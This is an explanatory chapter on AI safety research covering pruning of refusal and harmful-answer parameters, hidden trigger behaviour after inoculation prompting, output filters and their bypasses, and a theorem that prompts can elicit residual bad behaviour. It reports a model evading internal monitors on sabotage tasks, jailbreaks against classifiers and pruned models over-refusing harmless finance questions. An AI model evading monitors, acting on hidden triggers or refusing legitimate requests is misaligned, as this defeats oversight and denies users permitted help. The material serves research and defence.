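The evidence for a gate is stronger for safety refusals. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored replies to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (full compliance with specific information). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct all scored below 0.1 when asked directly. After the researchers pruned the parameters behind refusal, the scores rose to between 0.66 and 0.69.

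The researchers then tested whether they had to prune those parameters throughout the network. In each model, pruning only the ones in five to seven neighbouring layers (11 to 16 per cent of the network) produced the full effect. This is the result one would expect from a gate, which controls everything behind it from one place.

The ability to write harmful answers was spread much more widely through the network than refusal was. Orgad and colleagues identified parameters that helped the models write harmful replies, then looked for a run of consecutive layers in which pruning those parameters would have the full effect. In Llama, the run had to cover half the network, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough. Refusal training had therefore added a compact control over this ability, and removing the control exposed the ability.

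### Cutting out the harmful answer

Orgad and colleagues' main experiment left the gate alone and pruned the ability behind it. They first collected harmful replies from versions of the models in which they had disabled refusal. For each parameter, they then calculated

importance = parameter × slope of the loss with respect to that parameter

The loss is lower when the harmful reply is more probable, so a parameter with negative importance helps to produce the reply. For example, a parameter of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 has an importance of −0.1, and setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1. This estimate uses the slope at only one point, so the researchers also had to test the pruned models.

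Many of these parameters are also useful for harmless tasks. Orgad and colleagues therefore made a second ranking from ordinary instructions and replies, and excluded any of these parameters that were important there. They set the remaining ones to zero, about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion.

Pruning made the models much less harmful. On requests similar to those used to choose the parameters, with refusal disabled and an adversarial prompt added, harmfulness scores could fall by 97 per cent for Llama and the smaller Qwen model and by 92 per cent for the larger Qwen model, if a loss of up to 10 percentage points in trivia accuracy was allowed. Pruning worked less well in the same kind of test on a separate set of requests. Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46. Across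 five other types of attack, the reductions ranged from 32 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

Pruning the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size had almost no effect. Pruning the parameters ranked just below the chosen ones produced a smaller reduction. The reduction therefore depended on which parameters the researchers pruned.

The chosen parameters also weren't specific to one kind of harm. Pruning those identified from malware requests, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both the pruning and test categories.

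The pruned models usually refused when they could, but often produced repetitive or meaningless text once the researchers had also disabled refusal. In the terms of the first section's table, probability moved from harmful answers to garbled text. If a simple gate had been blocking the original answers, disabling it would have brought them back. The researchers had to prune the models to get this result, because safety training alone had left the harmful answers available.

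### How safety training changed the harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues nevertheless found that safety training had changed more than whether the model refuses. They call a behaviour separable if pruning can remove it without much damage to the model's other abilities, and producing harmful answers became more separable as training went on. OLMo-3-7B is useful for studying this because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points. The last column gives the harmfulness score before pruning, measured with refusal disabled and an adversarial prompt.

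| Stage of training | Reduction, adversarial prompt | Reduction, refusal also disabled | Score before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | – | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – | – |
| Imitation of good replies | 82.4% | 38.5% | 0.60 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 0.62 |

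After the imitation stage, pruning worked well only while the model could still refuse, which suggests that pruning mainly strengthened the refusals. After preference training, pruning worked even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training first creates a refusal mechanism, and that further training then concentrates part of what produces harmful answers in a small set of parameters. They call this concentration mechanistic compression.

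The last column shows that compression did not remove the harmful answers. With refusal disabled, the model was about as harmful after reinforcement learning as after imitation, although the training had made the harmful answers easier for a researcher to cut out.

The 10-point allowance is also large for this model, which answered only about 44 per cent of the trivia questions correctly. With an allowance of 5 points, the reductions with refusal disabled were 38.5, 83.1 and 72.8 per cent in the last three stages. Preference training still made the reduction much larger, but reinforcement learning did not increase it further.

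Results from other models are consistent with this. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 39.7 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Harmful answers were separable in the larger Qwen models but not in the one with 1.5 billion parameters, so size matters too. None of these comparisons isolates the cause. Each stage of OLMo's training introduced new data as well as a new method, and Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed to show whether preference training itself is responsible.

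### Why facts were harder to separate

The same pruning method failed to isolate factual knowledge. Orgad and colleagues used answers to 1,000 trivia questions to identify the parameters most important for recalling facts, then pruned them in varying amounts. As factual accuracy fell, the model's ability to produce harmful replies fell roughly in proportion. The researchers suggest that factual recall is a general-purpose ability that depends on basic language circuits the model also uses for other things.

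This suggests that falsehoods would be hard to remove in the same way. The false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, for example, probably depends on many of the parameters that a model uses to recall true facts about Sydney and Australia. But the experiment pruned correct recall and did not try to prune particular falsehoods, so it doesn't rule out a more precise method.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that the models' knowledge survived when they pruned harmful answers. Part of their evidence is that the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The models at first refused even these tasks, but did them fairly well once the researchers started the reply for them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the quality of Llama's explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2, and the quality of the smaller Qwen model's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. But Llama became worse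 at judging harmless requests, and wrongly called 32 per cent of them harmful, up from 2 per cent.

These tests show that a model can lose the ability to write a harmful reply but keep the ability to judge one. They are weaker evidence that it still knows the dangerous details, since someone can explain why malware is harmful without knowing how to write it. Further training on 30 harmful examples provides better evidence, because it restored much of the lost ability with too few examples to teach the material from scratch. The recovery was incomplete, and some of the new replies looked like instructions but contained nothing useful.

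Pruning also affected harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. On ordinary questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3 to 70.1 per cent. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but often apologised first. Some of the pruned parameters must therefore have helped the models to answer legitimate questions. The pruned parameters are necessary for many harmful replies, but they cannot produce them on their own. When the researchers kept only these parameters and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working.

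### When truthfulness weakens refusal

If refusal shares components with other functions, training aimed at one of those functions can change refusal by accident. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found such a link between truthfulness and safety refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested two existing methods that make a model more truthful by altering its activations, and both also made it comply with harmful requests more often.

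Researchers trained a small add-on to produce wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark based on common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the network's activations that led towards false answers. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction, with increasing strength.

| Strength of the push | Correct on TruthfulQA | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT |
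|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the most truthful setting, the model gave harmful replies to about 75 and 67 per cent of the requests in the two collections. But a strong push can disturb a network in many ways, so some of this increase may have little to do with truthfulness. At a strength of 2, where the disturbance was smaller, accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points and the share of harmful replies by only 1.4 and 2.5 points.

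Mahmoud and colleagues trace the trade-off to attention heads that take part in both behaviours. They switched off one head at a time and calculated

head's score = fall in log-probability of the wrong answer − fall in log-probability of the right answer

Suppose switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1. The head's score is the difference, 0.4, so it favours the wrong answer. The researchers used the same method to find heads that favour refusals over harmful replies, and many of these also favoured wrong answers. The push towards truthfulness weakened both groups.

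They then switched off the 20 heads with the greatest overlap, and the model complied with harmful requests much more often. Refusal therefore depends on those heads, but the experiment doesn't show that their role in hallucination caused the trade-off. Switching off heads that only supported refusal could have had the same effect.

Orgad and colleagues found that the parameters for refusing, explaining, detecting and producing harmful content hardly overlapped. This appears to conflict with the overlap described above, but the two studies compare different behaviours at different scales. An attention head contains many parameters, so two behaviours can depend on the same head without depending on the same parameters within it.

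Shared components could also explain why fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens safety. When Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters on common-sense questions, the share of harmful replies on AdvBench rose from 0.8 to 9.2 per cent. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, it rose to 2.9 per cent.

As a remedy, the researchers identified directions in the activations that are specific to refusal and removed any part of each training update that lies along them. For example, if refusal corresponded to the first of two coordinates, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). With this restriction, harmful replies on AdvBench stayed at 0.6 per cent, and average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks was 75.1 per cent, close to the 76.4 per cent of ordinary LoRA training.

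Protecting the refusal directions preserved refusal, which is better evidence about cause than the overlap alone. The method also used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA training did not, which could explain part of its advantage. Two other protective methods had access to the same prompts and did worse on AdvBench, so the prompts are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Inoculation prompting

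Refusal training hides answers that a model learned earlier. Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from learning a bad trait during fine-tuning, but what remains inside the network is also an open question there.

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, developers add to every training example an instruction that calls for the bad behaviour, such as a statement that the assistant is malicious. Most of the wider misbehaviour disappears when they leave the instruction out in normal use.

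One explanation is that the instruction accounts for the bad examples, so training does not need to change the model's general behaviour. Another is that the model acquires the trait as usual but learns to show it only when the instruction is present, which makes the instruction a switch, like the passwords in the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues. Both explanations predict the same replies when the instruction is absent.

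To test whether the misbehaviour is still there, researchers can restore the instruction and compare the result with a model that never received the harmful training. The comparison is needed because telling any model that it is malicious can make it behave badly. In experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, restoring such an instruction produced misaligned answers more than a third of the time. The original model gave them about as often with the same instruction, so this result alone is not evidence of a hidden trait.

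The switch was much clearer when the added text had nothing to do with bad behaviour. After training with short factual sentences, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland, the model rarely misbehaved without them. When one was added back, more than a fifth of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original model gave almost no misaligned answers. Factual sentences that had not appeared in training had the same effect. This could be a problem in practice, because companies' instructions to their models are full of factual statements.

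In both cases, the model still gave bad medical advice at roughly the level of a model trained without any added text when the prompt included the text used in training. The claim that this text acts as a switch is therefore well supported for the bad medical advice. For the wider misbehaviour, the evidence depends on the wording of the prompt and comes from one model and one set of training data.

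The activations also suggested a hidden trait, but this evidence was harder to interpret. The researchers measured misalignment using the average difference in activations between a misaligned model and the original. On this measure, a model trained on correct medical advice also moved partway toward the misaligned model, even though it behaved well, so some of the difference must reflect medical training in general.

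Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that harmful fine-tuning can cause, by pruning a model before that fine-tuning. They trained a copy of the model on the bad material and used its replies to find which parameters to remove from the original. The pruned model still learned to give bad medical advice just as well as an unpruned one, but it gave fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Pruning the parameters used in complying with harmful requests had a much weaker and less consistent effect, so such compliance and emergent misalignment seem to depend largely on different parameters.

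## Filters that check a model's output

An output filter, such as Method C in the first section, changes how many bad outputs reach the user. Unlike pruning and fine-tuning, it does not change the network, so the model writes bad outputs as often as before.

### Scores and thresholds

A filter uses a classifier, usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples, to score how likely a text is to be bad. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the reply, replaces it with a notice or sends the request to another model. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers when classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers on Anthropic's Opus 5 models also check the files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger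 them.

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's outputs are bad, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the good ones. For 100,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Delivered | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Good | 98,505 | 495 | 99,000 |

Bad outputs that reach the user make up 0.05 per cent of all outputs, and about a third of the blocked outputs are harmless. The harmless share of blocked outputs rises as bad outputs become rarer. If only one output in 10,000 were bad, about 98 per cent of the outputs blocked by the same filter would be harmless.

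Sending blocked requests to another model can introduce new errors. If the second model answered 10 per cent of the 1,445 blocked requests wrongly, it would give about 145 wrong answers, nearly three times the number of bad outputs the filter missed. A weaker model is a sensible substitute when the first model's answer could reveal dangerous information, but it may be a poor one when the first model's answer is false.

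The catch rate is also an average over a set of test cases. Someone who wants a bad output can search for cases the filter misses, so developers pay people to try to defeat their filters.

### Combining two filters

Suppose two filters each miss 5 per cent of bad outputs, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If they miss exactly the same outputs, the figure stays at 5 per cent and the second filter is useless. In general,

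share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the share to 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times the figure for independent filters.

Another rule is to block an output only if both filters flag it. The table compares the two rules for filters with independent errors.

| Rule | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs blocked |
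|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 0.5% |
| Block if either flags it | 0.25% | about 1% |
| Block only if both flag it | 9.75% | 0.0025% |

Developers often run a cheap filter first and send only the outputs it flags to a more expensive one. This saves money, but the second filter never checks the outputs that the first one misses. The first filter therefore needs a threshold low enough to flag nearly all bad outputs, which means it also flags many harmless ones.

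### An external check on wrong answers

A filter for false statements needs some way to recognise them. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that looks for signs of weak support. It asks the model the same question three times and measures how far the answers agree (A). It then rewords the question and measures how much the new reply overlaps with the original (P). Finally, it measures what share of the reply's main words appear in the documents supplied with the question (C). The gate blocks the answer if

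1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

Hintsanen compared this gate with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and with the two combined. Ten of the 50 test questions were answerable. The other 40 had missing, incomplete or contradictory evidence, so the correct response was to abstain. Ten of those 40 also came with a demand for a confident answer. Each cell gives the number of wrong answers out of 50, then the number of needless abstentions on the ten answerable questions.

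| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 15 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The gate worked worst on contradictory sources, where it let both GPT-4o models answer seven of the ten questions. A model that picks one source and sticks to it gives consistent answers in words that appear in the documents, so it scores well on all three measures. Checking whether a model's answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did, has the same weakness, because a model can repeat a mistake.

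Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism is sufficient alone and that combining them works best, but these results only weakly support that. For the two GPT-4o models, using both gave the same results as the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, using both prevented one more wrong answer in 50 than the instruction alone.

A second test used 100 questions without any documents and counted every answer as an error. GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 with the instruction alone, but on only 98 with the instruction and the gate. Adding a gate to the same replies cannot reduce abstentions, so the model probably wrote new replies for each condition. If so, a difference of two percentage points can arise by chance, and that is as large as the gain for GPT-3.5-turbo in the first test.

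In this second test, GPT-3.5-turbo's abstentions rose from 62 with the instruction to 100 with the gate. But C is always zero when there are no documents, which makes the gate much stricter. A rule that blocked every answer without a supporting document would have scored just as well.

The experiment is too small to measure the rate of needless abstentions precisely. The gate caused none on ten answerable questions, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. Hintsanen wrote the 50 questions by hand, used one wording of the instruction and tested only older models from one company. The combined system also makes about 22 calls to the model for each question, which would be expensive in ordinary use.

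### Large tests of safety filters

Developers have tested filters for harmful text on a much larger scale. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic, the first version reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

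The filters wrongly flagged specialists' questions more often than that average suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a harder science benchmark. The paper attributes these mistakes mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

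The first version of Constitutional Classifiers judged the prompt and the reply separately, and testers found harmful replies that looked harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation, in batches of tokens as the model writes. The new classifier was harder to defeat but used 50 per cent more compute.

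To reduce the cost, they added a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's own activations at each token. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an external classifier. For that traffic, the system uses

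final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful reply can begin with the same words as a harmless one, and the probe should not flag those words. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error by the exponential of its score, as in a softmax. If three tokens have scores of −2, −2 and 3, the third gets about 99 per cent of the weight, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the first two as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token could not trigger the filter.

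The probe and the external classifier worked better together than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 attempts to obtain harmful information, the scores of these two were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. The probe uses the protected model's activations while an external classifier uses the text, which may explain why they make different mistakes.

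The table compares four versions of the system. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative cost | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
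| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the last system uses less compute than the first is stronger than the evidence that it is safer. The last system had about a quarter as many failures per attempt, but testers found only one failure in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have expected 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

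Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the 0.38 per cent reported for the original system. The drop is about a third when measured from the first system in the table, which refused 0.073 per cent of requests. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

No attack on the final system obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The paid testers found no such attack on the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result for the final system therefore depends partly on who tested it and how hard they tried.

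Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack on the first system, and to 49.0 per cent under another. The difference between the two suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

### Abilities that developers keep

Some abilities are too useful for developers to remove. A model that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software, but it can also help a criminal break into it. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports testing the model without its production safeguards. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, two tests of turning known flaws into working attacks. Expert-led assessments found that it could also use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened browsers.

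The released version helps with tasks such as reviewing and repairing code, but refuses to write even a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI plans to loosen this restriction for defensive work through an access programme called Daybreak. Besides using a filter, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, so a user who sees a refusal can't necessarily tell which safeguard caused it.

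Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic products from June 2026, allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos and gave access to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's classifiers prevented it from making any progress on cybersecurity tests that included no attempt to evade the safeguards. More than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions. The blocked abilities are therefore still in Fable's parameters, and Anthropic can restore them for a chosen customer without further training.

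### Whether a filter can catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can defeat every efficient filter if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. The main tool is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long time to solve. In one such puzzle, the solution is the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. If n is the product of two large primes, the person who chose the primes has a shortcut, but researchers believe everyone else must do the squarings one after another.

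For filters that check prompts, the proof constructs a model with enough time to solve a puzzle that hides a harmful instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell a prompt containing this puzzle from a harmless one. This limit applies to the kind of filter developers would prefer to use, one that is fast and costs little to run.

The theorem about output filters holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's.

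The proof doesn't show that filters fail on every model. Ball and colleagues constructed the second model and the standard of harm for the proof, and neither the model nor the filter has direct access to that standard. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs about prompts may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them.

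Ball and colleagues also point out that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) repeats this condition when it restates the result. A program can detect a repeated phrase, so the theorem does not prevent filtering of that kind of incoherence. The theorem is more relevant when the harm depends on distant consequences, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers.

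The output theorem also assumes that the filter receives only the prompt and the reply, so it does not directly cover a probe that reads the model's activations. This is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that safety requires access to the model's internals.

### Updates, audits and copied models

A developer can change a filter without retraining the model. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic adds that weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique had not given access to Fable's most dangerous abilities. The government lifted the controls at the end of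 the month.

Developers can also make a filter less strict. When Anthropic launched Fable, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that people could use the model for other subjects while it improved the filter. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology questions led to about 85 per cent fewer switches to a weaker model in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

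Outside experts can test a filter separately from the model, and US government researchers tested both the old and new cybersecurity classifiers for Fable. Users can complain about a filter's mistakes only if they know it exists. Anthropic at first hid the effect of a Fable safeguard against developing advanced language models. After criticism, it apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, but that users might see more false alarms.

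A filter may need new tests whenever the model changes. OpenAI uses classifiers to check Astra's written reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, which takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. OpenAI therefore treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well.

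A filter works only where someone runs it. Anthropic is concerned about distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Fable's answers, because the resulting model could have many of the same abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers are also meant to detect distillation, but they can't filter the output of a copy that already exists. Anyone can also download an open model's parameters and run it without a filter. A filtered output may be very hard for an ordinary user to recover, but anyone who runs the model can recover it by leaving the filter out.

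## The argument that any remaining probability can be raised by a prompt

Fine-tuning leaves every output with some probability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a prompt can raise whatever probability is left. Their abstract makes this claim for any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework", so how much it covers depends on the framework's assumptions.

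### A model with a good part and a bad part

The Behavior Expectation Bounds framework scores every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is measured as the average score of the next sentence it would write.

The main assumption is that the model is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

probability of a text = α × probability under the bad part + (1 − α) × probability under the good part

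The parts could correspond to two groups of authors in the training data, one rude and one polite. Without a prompt, the model writes like the rude authors with probability α. A prompt changes this weight because it is evidence about which group is writing. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of the bad part = old odds × (prompt's probability under the bad part ÷ its probability under the good part)

Suppose α is 1 in 1,000 and each sentence of a prompt is about 7.4 (e^2) times as likely under the bad part as under the good part. The bad part's weight rises to 0.7 per cent after one sentence, 5 per cent after two, 29 per cent after three, 75 per cent after four and 96 per cent after five.

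The theorem has four premises:

1. The bad part has a weight α above zero.
2. The bad part behaves badly after every prompt. Whatever text comes before, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
3. The two parts stay different. After any number of sentences, the KL divergence between their next sentences is on average more than β. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty strength β in the training formulas.)
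4. Prompts can be as long as necessary.

If all four hold, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof shows that, over a certain set of texts with n sentences, the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes' rule averages more than nβ, so at least one text in the set must reach nβ. Overcoming the initial odds against the bad part takes log 1/α, and making the good part's remaining influence small enough takes a further log 1/ε. The constant log 4 allows for the largest possible difference between two scores, which is 2, with some room to spare.

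### Why making the bad part rarer helps so little

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Meta's LLaMA models that log 1/α could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20, the bad part has a weight of about 1 in 485 million. With β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or 2.4 sentences. Squaring α, which makes the bad part another 485 million times rarer, raises this to only 4.4 sentences. Over the full ranges, the length is about 1 to 7 sentences. These are upper limits, so shorter prompts may work.

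The protection is weak because each sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad part by e^β, or about 22,000 at β = 10. At that value, a developer would have to make the bad part about 22,000 times rarer to make the required prompt one sentence longer. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, reward training could reduce a bad reply's odds by at most the same factor.

Choosing the best of several replies has the same weakness. In best-of-n selection, the system samples n replies, scores them and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. The user sees a bad reply only if all n are bad. If the bad part has a weight of 0.1, the chance that ten replies are all bad is 1 in 10 billion. But if a prompt has raised the weight to 0.999, the chance is 99 per cent. With 1,000 replies, it is 37 per cent at a weight of 0.999 and 99.9 per cent at 0.999999. Under the theorem,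 the prompt therefore needs only (log n)/β more sentences, or about 0.7 for 1,000 replies at β = 10.

According to Wolf and colleagues, truncated or greedy decoding does not help either, because after such a prompt the bad part's tokens are no longer unlikely.

Instructions that the operator places before the user's prompt should help more. Under further assumptions, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of these instructions. With values fitted for one behaviour, ten sentences of instructions would add about 20 sentences to that length, at 90 per cent confidence. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect because they are evidence for the good part, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

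Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model. The prompts in these examples are so short that the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would also rule out most ordinary uses.

### The experiments with Llama 2

Nobody knows how to separate a real model into a good part and a bad part, so the researchers used stand-ins. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with human feedback, to express undesirable attitudes. They report results for two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

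To estimate β, they treated the unchanged chat model as the good part and a fine-tuned copy as the bad part. For agreeableness, the divergence between them stayed above about 20 as the prompts grew longer, and for immigration it was about half as large.

The researchers then tested whether prompts could make the chat model behave like a bad copy of itself. The divergence between the two models fell as the prompts got longer, and a line fitted to the first three sentences implied that the chat model would start behaving like the bad copy after about three sentences. To check this, the researchers sampled 32 replies at each length for ten prompts and classified them by hand. The replies changed at roughly the predicted length. Adding the default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence, much less than the theorem allows.

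These two experiments are in tension. Their bad copies were trained on differently formatted text, and the chat model gave way in the second experiment but resisted throughout in the first, which is why it could serve as the good part. If the copy in the first experiment had been a part of the chat model with some weight α, the theory predicts that the model would have moved towards it too. Either that copy did not resemble any part of the model, or the model does not update on evidence as a mixture would. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins are approximate, but argue that they should resemble the true parts if the model's original training data was similar to the fine-tuning text.

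The results also cover only the first sentence of each reply, and the next sentence could be well behaved. They show that a prompt can change the attitudes a model expresses, but they don't show that it can recover a deleted fact. The theorem is likewise about a tendency rather than knowledge. If developers had removed the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, the bad part would lack it too, and a prompt that brought out that part might produce only a confident wrong answer or gibberish.

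Wolf and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B, which had no feedback training. Its estimated β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that feedback training lowers α but raises β, which makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

For example, suppose log 1/α is 4 and β is 2 before training, and training raises them to 20 and 10. The bad part becomes about 9 million times rarer, but the guaranteed prompt shortens from 3.8 sentences to 2.4.

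The evidence for this conjecture is limited, and Wolf and colleagues leave it open. The stand-ins for the base and chat models again used different formatting, which could explain some of the difference in β. In the actual replies, the base model misbehaved after a single sentence, when the chat model was still giving only good replies. Feedback training therefore gave some protection, but it did not last long.

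### Do language models have such a part?

The softmax gives every sentence a positive probability, but that does not mean a model has a part that behaves badly after every prompt. A model could write a false sentence 1 per cent of the time, at random, whatever text came before. Repeated sampling would soon produce a falsehood, but no prompt could raise the rate above 1 per cent.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model has no suitable bad part. A part that always wrote falsehoods would need a fixed weight α, however long the text. But the model writes n false sentences in a row with probability 0.01^n, which eventually falls below any fixed number. If texts could be at most 1,000 sentences long, a bad part could exist with α = 0.01^1,000 and β ≈ 4.6. The theorem would then require a prompt of just over 1,000 sentences, which is longer than the limit.

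This example is extreme, since real models respond to their prompts. But a model might begin a harmful reply and then stop and refuse. A part of the model that can recover like this does not behave badly after every prompt, so the theorem does not cover it.

Wolf and colleagues reply that any model of text can be written as a sum of components, such as one for each source in its training data, and they group these components into a worse half and a better half. This shows that a mixture exists, but not that its worse half is bad enough for the argument to work. A rude author may reply politely to a polite letter, and fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a prompt as well as how much weight it gives to each source.

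Wolf and colleagues also report that a simple classifier could separate the network's activations for desirable and undesirable statements with about 95 per cent accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. But this does not show that the model's probabilities are a weighted sum of two parts. They point out that the softmax prevents a direct inference from separable activations to such a sum, and they show only that the probabilities can be split approximately in this way under certain conditions.

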